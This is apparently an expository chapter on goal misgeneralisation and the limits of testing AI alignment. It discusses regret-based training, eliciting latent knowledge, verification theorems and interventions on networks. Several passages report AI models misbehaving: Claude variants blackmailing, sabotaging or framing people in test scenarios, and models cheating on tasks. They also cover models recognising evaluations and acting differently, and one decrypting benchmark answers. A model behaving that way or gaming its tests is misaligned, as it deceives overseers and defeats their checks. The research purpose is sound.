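An adversary that minimised return would be much less useful, because it could choose mazes in which walls block the way to the cheese. Every policy gets a return of 0 in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most runs about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. Every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that maximises regret gains no regret by choosing one.

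### How well regret-based training works

Real training programs can only approximate this adversary. The methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. One method, called *replay* here, can store only levels from the ordinary training mix. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. Both need a value for the best possible return in a level, which they normally estimate as the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran versions that calculated it exactly.

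The experiments used three environments. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The levels that separated the goal from the proxy had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting keys it didn't need.

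With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some methods still did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they test levels as well as train on them.

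Each of the other methods also had a share of distinguishing levels below which its agents pursued the proxy. If the ordinary mix contains no distinguishing levels, replay has none to store, and ACCEL's standard edits could not create one. A version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese anywhere worked even when α was 0, but its designers had supplied the missing levels through those edits. In the key environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance in a level with few chests, so the highest return so far can be well below what is possible. This makes the estimated regret too low, and the adversary neglects those levels.

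Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish environment with a distinguishing share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy as training continued past 200 million steps, as expected if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not achieve what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

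All these results assume that designers can train the agent in levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and that the reward is correct there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. Suppose the reward came from a sensor that registers the mouse in the corner, whether or not the cheese is there. A mouse that always went to the corner would then have no measured regret in any level, and the second theorem would guarantee that it pursued the proxy competently. The method finds situations where the agent's behaviour and the reward disagree, so it depends on the reward being trustworthy, and training feedback may not be.

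### Relations that hold in every environment

A similar problem arises with classifiers, and researchers have tried to solve it by comparing several training environments. Suppose a model has to predict from hospital records whether patients have an illness, and half of them do. Feature 1 is the result of a blood test. Feature 2 is whether staff used a portable scanner, which they tend to do for patients who already look ill. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the correct diagnosis.

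| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (blood test) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Feature 2 (scanner) | 90% | 70% | 80% |

With records from Hospital 1 alone, the scanner looks like the better guide. If the hospitals' records are mixed and their names removed, the scanner and the blood test look equally good. Only a comparison between hospitals shows that the blood test, unlike the scanner, has a stable relation to the illness. A model that relied on the scanner could do badly in a third hospital where staff used portable scanners for other reasons.

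The instability also affects a model that uses both features. Suppose that the blood test indicates illness and the scanner does not, and that the two make errors independently. The probability of illness is then

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

in Hospital 1, but about 63% in Hospital 2. The best answer for the same patient is "healthy" in one hospital and "ill" in the other, so no fixed rule based on both features is best in both places.

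Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced a method based on this idea, *invariant causal prediction*, in 2016. They assume that the environments differ because of interventions on the system, but that none of these interventions changes how the target depends on its direct causes. A relation that stays the same across environments is then a candidate for the causal one. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks, which must learn their own features from raw data such as images. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes their method as looking for a representation of the input on which a single classifier achieves the lowest possible error in every environment.

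"Error" here has to be measured on the model's probabilities as well as its answers. For a model that sees only the scanner, "follow the scanner" is the best yes-or-no rule in both hospitals, so the scanner would pass a test based on answers alone. It fails once the model has to state its confidence, which should be 90% in one hospital and 70% in the other. The method also treats stability across hospitals as a sign of the right rule, but a proxy can be stable too. If staff in both hospitals used portable scanners in the same way, the scanner would also pass the test with probabilities.

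Two environments are enough in this example because there is only one unstable feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which the features vary randomly around averages that depend on the correct label, and the input is a linear mixture of the features. They showed that Arjovsky and colleagues' method reliably finds the stable features in this model only if there are more environments than unstable features.

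With fewer environments, a combination of unstable features can look stable. Suppose measurements A and B have the following averages for ill patients, the negatives of those averages for healthy patients, and equal random variation everywhere.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| A + B | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Neither measurement, A or B, is stable, but their sum behaves identically in the first two hospitals. A model trained on those two hospitals can use the sum in addition to the genuinely stable features, and the method selects this model because it makes fewer errors than one that uses the stable features alone. The sum behaves differently in the third hospital, and no other weighting of A and B gives the same result in all three. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more unstable features than there are environments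 to train on.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear mixtures is worse. They construct a classifier that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data. In environments sufficiently unlike those in training, it relies on the unstable features for nearly every input, and if their relation to the label has reversed, it is almost always wrong. The bracket networks that applied a first-symbol rule only to unfamiliar strings had the same structure. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, this result shows that the bad solution passes the test, not that training will find it. The only general guarantee holds when the training environments roughly cover the range of possible ones, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then do just as well.

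### What selects a goal when the data do not

When several goals fit the training data equally well, the agent's architecture and training history influence which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape, although both fit the training data equally well.

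The way an agent receives its observations can also affect whether it learns the intended goal or a proxy. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish environment, the mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, with the dish's position marked in six grids and the cheese's in only one. The five extra copies add no information, but when the researchers marked the dish in a single grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust with very few levels that distinguished the two goals. Each set of additional copies made agents trained in the ordinary way more likely to go for the dish.

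Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such influences systematically in 298 agents from 190 training pipelines. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Many agents then trained in a second stage with a different goal object, and some mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first, if any, in 100 trials per pair.

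Training had not taught the agents how to choose between most of these objects, so their choices could have been inconsistent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, where a larger difference in scores meant a stronger preference. Scores fitted to an agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that their training rewards had not determined.

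Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow line. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. So even within one set of experiments, agents did not consistently favour shape or colour.

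Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned to value the new feature less. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more highly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

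### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model called *latent policy gradients*. It assigns a value to each feature and adds these up to get an object's total value. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed target. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 2, every feature starts at 0, and the two features of a goal share any increase equally.

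| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the second stage begins in the third row, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Red and cross share the remaining increase of 1. This explains why the diamond persists, why red has the higher value and why the preference for crosses is weak. It also predicts that order matters only when the two goals share a feature, as Brown and Young found in their agents.

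In the full model, an agent learns features at different speeds, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. The fitted speeds were about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. The model therefore predicts that a red-cross agent will favour shape over colour and a red-diamond agent will favour colour over shape, which matches how the two agents behaved.

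The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out trials in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its prediction error was only about 1% higher for pipelines not used in fitting. A version that used only the last stage of training reached 77.3%. A version that used both goals but ignored their order reached 87.1%, so order accounts for little of the overall variation.

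Brown and Young's method uses information about how similar networks have resolved similar ambiguities, but it does not remove the ambiguity in any agent's training data. It may therefore fail for new kinds of network, as predictions from settings did for the bracket networks. They tested only one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, though their model did carry over from one-stage to two-stage training with a much smaller error than guessing. They trained each agent with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much preferences vary between runs of the same training.

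### Language models trained on cases like the test

Language models are trained in several stages, and a good test result after the last stage can have more than one explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The tests placed Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. An earlier version, Claude Sonnet 4, did something of this kind in 22% of trials.

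Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. However, training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits.

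A second approach used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant is not tempted itself and has no tools to act with, so these examples look unlike the test. Training on them produced the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did best overall in the audits.

After a model is trained on cases like the test, a low rate of misbehaviour has at least two possible explanations. The model may have become less willing to do harm in general, or it may have learned how to behave in stories of this kind. The test scenarios can no longer separate these explanations well, so they have become what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call non-distinguishing. The audits can separate them because they include other situations. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model,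 on test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Dissimilarity was probably only one reason the advice conversations worked. Claude had also reviewed each conversation beforehand and rewritten the answer to fit the *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19%, hardly better than before training, so unfamiliar situations with mediocre answers would have achieved little.

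Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original problem came from a gap in Claude's earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its first training texts, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of these texts were aimed at the test scenarios. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This resembles how early goals persisted in Brown and Young's mazes, but Kutasov and colleagues say that they do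 not fully understand why their methods work.

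## Limits of testing: fallible evaluators, recognised tests and computational cost

Adding situations where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour does not help if the person scoring the model cannot tell which behaviour is right, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Other such situations exist but would take far too long to find.

### Answers the evaluator cannot check

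In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. The forecast may look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has tampered with the camera. To forecast correctly in the second case, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report the information it holds, including facts that people cannot check.

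Developers can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, for example about scenes with clumsy tampering. Two different reporters do equally well on these questions, however many the developers ask. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If skilful tampering makes the camera keep showing a diamond that is gone, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is there.

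Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal gives an honest answer that is not truthful. For an agent with enough capability and information, the two coincide, so rewarding true answers would reward honesty. But developers can only reward answers that their evaluator believes to be true. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe is an *evaluation simulator*.

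In their main example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an agent learns to predict whether code is correct.

| Code | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Bug too subtle for the engineer | correct | faulty | correct |

Suppose training contains only the first two kinds of code. Every label is right, but both agents earn the full reward. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*: two goals have the same set of optimal policies in every training distribution. Their Lemma 1 assumes that training may return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. Such training may return an agent with the wrong goal if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere. Theorem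 5.2 applies this to honesty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may return the evaluation simulator.

Designers could solve this problem in the mazes with cheese by adding levels that separated the two goals. Here the separating cases are the subtle bugs, which the engineer labels wrongly. If they make up 1% of the training examples, the simulator matches every label and the honest agent only 99% of them. More generally, if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal there is an evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1). More exact training, which helped in the mazes, would therefore do harm. An adversary that looks for high regret would also do harm, because it would pick out the subtle bugs and train the agent to overlook them.

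A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the label differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer misses 30% of subtle bugs and the agent cannot predict which ones, "faulty" is still the best guess about the label for code with such a bug, and honesty remains optimal. If the engineer misses 60%, "correct" becomes the better guess. Theorem 5.1 also requires an exactly optimal agent, so in practice an honest agent that loses 1% of the reward might survive training.

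Developers can extend what they can check by planting subtle bugs themselves, because they then know the right label without having to find the bug. This rules out an agent that imitates the original engineer, but not one that imitates somebody who knows about the planted bugs. The second agent would still mislabel kinds of bug that nobody knows how to plant.

### Whether training might favour honesty anyway

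Theorem 5.2 holds only if the training strategy is *indifferent* between capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it may return any of them. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, because the simulator is one of the capable agents. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that training will not produce a simulator, but it does not show that training is likely to produce one.

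The theorem would not apply if training had an inductive bias towards honesty. Inductive biases can be strong. Every one-layer bracket network trained with weight decay learned to count, although a rule based on nesting fitted the data equally well. But developers would need a reason to believe that the bias favours honesty, and good answers to easy questions do not provide one. They could get indirect evidence by training an agent on labels from a deliberately weak evaluator, then checking the agent's answers to harder questions that the experimenters can judge. Friedl and colleagues call for studies of whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

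Christiano and colleagues tried to design a bias of this kind. One proposal was to penalise reporters during training if they work with many predictors. The human simulator needs only the forecast video, so it would give sensible answers even when connected to a different predictor, whereas the translator is more specific to one predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor and answering with nonsense when connected to any other. If the predictor is simple to describe, the simulator would have little to memorise.

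Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can also satisfy this by treating the internal state as a random number and using it to choose among the situations that would fit the video.

These counterexamples show that the penalties could fail, but nobody has shown that training would find such contrived reporters. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, but they wanted a method that works in the worst case. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

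The result covers only training strategies that depend on behaviour, so it also does not apply to feedback based on the agent's internals. If developers could read what an agent believes, they could reward answers that match those beliefs. They would first need a reliable way to identify a belief inside a network.

### Tests the model recognises

Suppose a summing program checks whether a question comes from a test script, then uses the formula n(n+1)/2 if it does and returns 0 if it doesn't. Testing n = 101 exposed the stored table, but this program passes the scripted test for every n. A tester can't expose it if the program identifies all of the tester's questions as tests.

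*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identification problem. An agent is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether it is being tested. The signal may be just the format of a prompt, and the agent need not understand what it means. A hypothesis about the agent's alignment specifies how the agent would behave in every situation. The hypothesis is *verifiable* under a set of tests if the test data identify it.

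Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tests cover a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses agree throughout the tests and diverge elsewhere.

So no test in the set can distinguish those two hypotheses. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which can hold even for a program that recognises nothing, such as the stored table. Evaluation awareness is a reason why more tests may not help, since the new tests may carry the same signal as the old ones.

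In a simulation, agents have to cross a grid that contains lava, and in the test layouts guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent always takes the safe path. Another does so only where there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48%. Santos-Grueiro also presents a small language model whose behaviour depends on a test signal.

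Tests remain useful despite the theorem. If a model misbehaves in a test, the tester has found a real fault, whatever the model would do elsewhere. Passing a test is also evidence. Suppose a tester starts with these probabilities and then sees no misbehaviour in 50 tests.

| Hypothesis | Before | After 50 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never misbehaves | 50% | 83% |
| Misbehaves in a tenth of cases, tested or not | 40% | 0.3% |
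| Misbehaves only outside tests | 10% | 17% |

The tests nearly eliminate the second hypothesis, so the model is more likely to be safe than before. But the odds between the first and third remain 5 to 1, and further tests of this kind cannot change them.

How far a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use depends on how well it can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from the amount of information in the signal, and a simpler calculation gives a similar one. Suppose that tests and real cases are equally common, and that a model misbehaves in a share p of tests and a larger share q of real cases. Somebody who knew only whether the model misbehaved could guess "real" when it did and "test" when it did not. That person would be right in a share

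½ + (q − p)/2

of cases. The model's behaviour cannot reveal more about the situation than the model itself can detect, so this share cannot exceed the model's own best accuracy. If the model can do no better than 55%, q can exceed p by at most 10 percentage points. Testers can therefore make a clean result more informative by making their tests harder to recognise, as well as by adding new ones.

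### How well current models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a test, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. They then calculated the probability that a model scores a random test transcript higher than a random one from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The probabilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

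A score of 0.89 implies that, with the right cut-off, the model could label at least 76% of cases correctly if tests and real use were equally common. By the calculation above, its rate of misbehaviour could differ by more than 50 percentage points between tests and real use. Recognition would permit a difference this large, but nobody observed one in this experiment. The models also read finished transcripts, whereas a model in the middle of a task has seen less.

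Asking directly should give an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if the model answers honestly. A model that concealed its ability would get a low score, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for such concealment. Their real conversations come from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. The scores also depend on which model took part in a conversation, and every judge rated conversations with Claude as more like real use.

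Testers can try to weaken the signal by building tests from real conversations. In 2025, Williams and colleagues proposed removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the identity of the model in the original conversation accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the judges' scores.

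Models also recognise tests without being asked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model that was supposed to search the web for obscure facts instead recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. This is only a lower limit on how often they recognised tests, since a model can recognise one without writing that it has.

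Measuring how much recognition changes behaviour is harder. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the audit results, or in which direction.

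An experimenter can measure part of the effect of test recognition by telling the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and its author calls the results very tentative. It also measures only the response to being told. Fable 5.2 may have recognised some of the runs without the added line as tests too, in which case 34% could understate how often it would cheat on a similar task in real use.

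### One result with two causes

Even if a model ignores signs of a test and the tester can judge every answer, the input that matters may be too hard to find. Suppose a summing program is right for every n except one 20-digit number. Trying all 20-digit numbers at a million per second would take nearly three million years. Someone who can read the program might find the exception in seconds, if the number appears there in plain form.

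In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether there are cases in which reading the program would not help either. His example is Fermat's test for prime numbers, which a computer can run quickly even on very large numbers. A number n passes the test if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a, where a is a chosen number smaller than n. With a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, and 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8.

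Every prime passes Fermat's test for every a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets it for a different reason, the coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

The second cause is rare, so testing a few random numbers would probably not reveal it, but a search can make it common. If a program looks for a multiple of 3 that is larger than 3 and passes the test for every a, no prime qualifies, and the smallest number it can find is 561. Similarly, a system that searches for actions after which the camera shows a diamond may select tampering if protecting the diamond is harder.

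A better test separates the causes by looking at smaller powers of a on the way to aⁿ⁻¹. For n = 561 and a = 2, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it also leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 cannot be prime. This test is also fast, but people knew Fermat's test long before anyone found a better one in the 1970s. Christiano sees no obvious way to derive the better test automatically from Fermat's, so a training method might well find only Fermat's.

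He hopes that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently, and he knows of no clear counterexample. But he sees only about a 20% chance that some precise version of this is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search for them.

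If the conjecture is false, rewarding honest reports would not help either, because training cannot produce a reporter that makes a distinction no efficient algorithm can make. Inspecting the network's internals would run into the same limit. One could even say such a predictor does not know whether the diamond is safe. Christiano's fallback proposals include sensors so well protected that deceiving them would be harder than doing the task properly.

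### Sound, general and fast verification

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure can fully guarantee that a system is aligned. The procedure, or *verifier*, receives a network and declares it aligned or unaligned. Agarwal considers three properties:

- *Soundness*: the verifier certifies a network only if its true alignment score is high enough.
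- *Generality*: it certifies every network with a high enough score, and the certificate covers all possible inputs.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

The theorem states that no verifier has all three properties. Agarwal supports it with three lemmas, each of which assumes two of the properties and rules out the third. Two of the proofs have serious problems, but each lemma implies that the three properties cannot hold together, so one sound proof is enough.

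One of the lemmas relies on reordering a network's neurons, which changes its internals but not its function. Agarwal assumes that two networks with the same function can differ in alignment, and that a sound verifier must treat them alike. But the theorem also requires alignment to be a *semantic* property, one that depends only on the function, so two networks with the same function cannot differ in alignment. These requirements contradict each other unless Agarwal means two different properties, in which case the lemmas do not concern the same verification problem.

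Most of the evidence that networks with the same function differ in alignment comes from networks with different functions. Agarwal cites the CoinRun agents and D'Amour and colleagues' underspecified models, which behaved alike in training but differently in new situations, so their functions were different. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input will still do so after any shift in the inputs, though retraining or altering them may affect them differently.

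Another proof assumes that a fast verifier can only try a limited number of inputs. That is true of a tester who sees only outputs, but a verifier with the weights can reason about infinitely many inputs at once. For example, the verifier can tell without trying any value of x that the network 3 · ReLU(2x − 2) + 5 · ReLU(x + 1) never gives a negative output, because neither ReLU can be negative and both multipliers are positive.

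The remaining proof relies on established results about how much computation verification takes. Exact verification is NP-complete even for simple properties, such as whether a ReLU network's output always stays below some limit. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no verifier can answer every such question correctly in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. For idealised transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited written reasoning, no algorithm can decide every case. A real model with a fixed maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so checking them all is possible in principle, but there are far too many to check in practice.

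These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular network may be easy to verify. Agarwal proposes to restore tractability by limiting the inputs, but that alone is not enough, because the problem is NP-complete even for a bounded range of inputs. A verifier can be both sound and fast if it is allowed to leave some safe networks uncertified. One such method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Take the network

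ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between 0 and 4. The first term lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 3, so the method concludes that the output lies between −3 and 4. The true range is 0 to 1. The method can correctly certify that the output never exceeds 4, but not that it is never negative, although that is also true.

A developer can also accept a statistical guarantee, running enough random tests to bound the failure rate. The bound holds only if situations are drawn in the same way as the tests, the evaluator would have noticed a failure, and the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

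## Looking inside: what interventions on the network add

Anyone with a network's weights can read the numbers it computes partway through a run and also overwrite them. Overwriting them is called an intervention, and it can distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input. But the researcher has to specify which numbers in the network represent which quantity in the algorithm, and much of the disagreement about this evidence concerns that step.

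### Swapping part of one run into another

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "no" if only one pair matches. Different algorithms can compute this function. One works out whether the first pair matches, stores the result and then checks the other pair. Another stores the first item and does all the comparing at the end.

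An *interchange intervention* can distinguish them. The researcher runs the network on a *donor* input and saves the activations of one component (the numbers it outputs). She then runs the network on a *base* input, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. In this example, the base is A A B C, for which the answer is "no", and the donor is D D F F.

| What the component stores | In the base run | In the donor run | Answer after the swap |
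|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair matches | it matches | it matches | no |
| The first item | A | D | yes |

If the component stores the first item, the rest of the network now compares D with A. Neither pair matches any more, and the answer changes to "yes". If the component stores only the fact that the first pair matches, the swap changes nothing.

An algorithm is *causally aligned* with a network if every such swap has the same effect on the network's answer as the corresponding change has on the algorithm's. Researchers usually report the share of swaps for which the effects match, called *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and presents it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

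### Two networks with the same outputs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built a pair of tiny networks for which we can calculate exactly how much internal access helps. Each network has four units that are either on or off.

In the recurrent network, a unit switches on if an odd number of the other three were on a step earlier. Each unit follows this rule with a reliability between 78% and 85%. After two steps, unit 1 tends to return to its own starting state, because the starting states of the other units each enter the sum twice and cancel. Allowing for errors, it matches its starting state 57.8% of the time. The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability. After two copies, the output matches the input if both copies were right or both were wrong:

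0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578.

An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later therefore learns nothing about which network she has, however many trials she runs. She can tell the networks apart by looking inside after one step, when unit 2 depends only on unit 1 in the chain but on units 1, 3 and 4 in the recurrent network. If the recurrent network is the true one and the sensor misreads one time in ten, recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

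The tie holds only at this delay. He and colleagues report that another recording or intervention broke every equivalence they constructed.

Access to only some of a network's units can leave some of its properties undetermined. In a similar network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of two numbers that measure how reliable those units are. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 fit the data as well as 0.64 and 0.5, since both pairs multiply to 0.32. The same problem arose with the output abx, where an experimenter could learn ab but not a or b. Longer recordings do not help, but setting one of the unrecorded units a single time removes the ambiguity.

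### The price of a claim

He and colleagues generalise from such cases to any claim about a mechanism. They call a stopping rule a *certificate* if it asserts a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. Their central quantity, D\*, measures how much an average trial tells the experimenter against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false:

D\* = max over plans [ min over falsifying mechanisms ( average information per trial ) ].

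A plan says how often to use each available intervention and recording. The information in a trial is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the true mechanism gave to the result divided by the probability that the falsifying mechanism gave to it. If D\* is zero, some falsifying mechanism predicts the same data or comes arbitrarily close to doing so, and no amount of data can certify the claim. Otherwise, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim in the end needs on average at least

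log(1/α) / D\*

trials. With α = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3, so a D\* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials.

The size of D\* depends on how close the truth is to the claim's threshold. Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain component changes a model's answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, D\* is about 0.017 and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, D\* is about 0.0006 and the minimum is about 5,200 trials. Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials.

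A claim can therefore be identified in principle and still be far too expensive to establish.

### Counting attention heads

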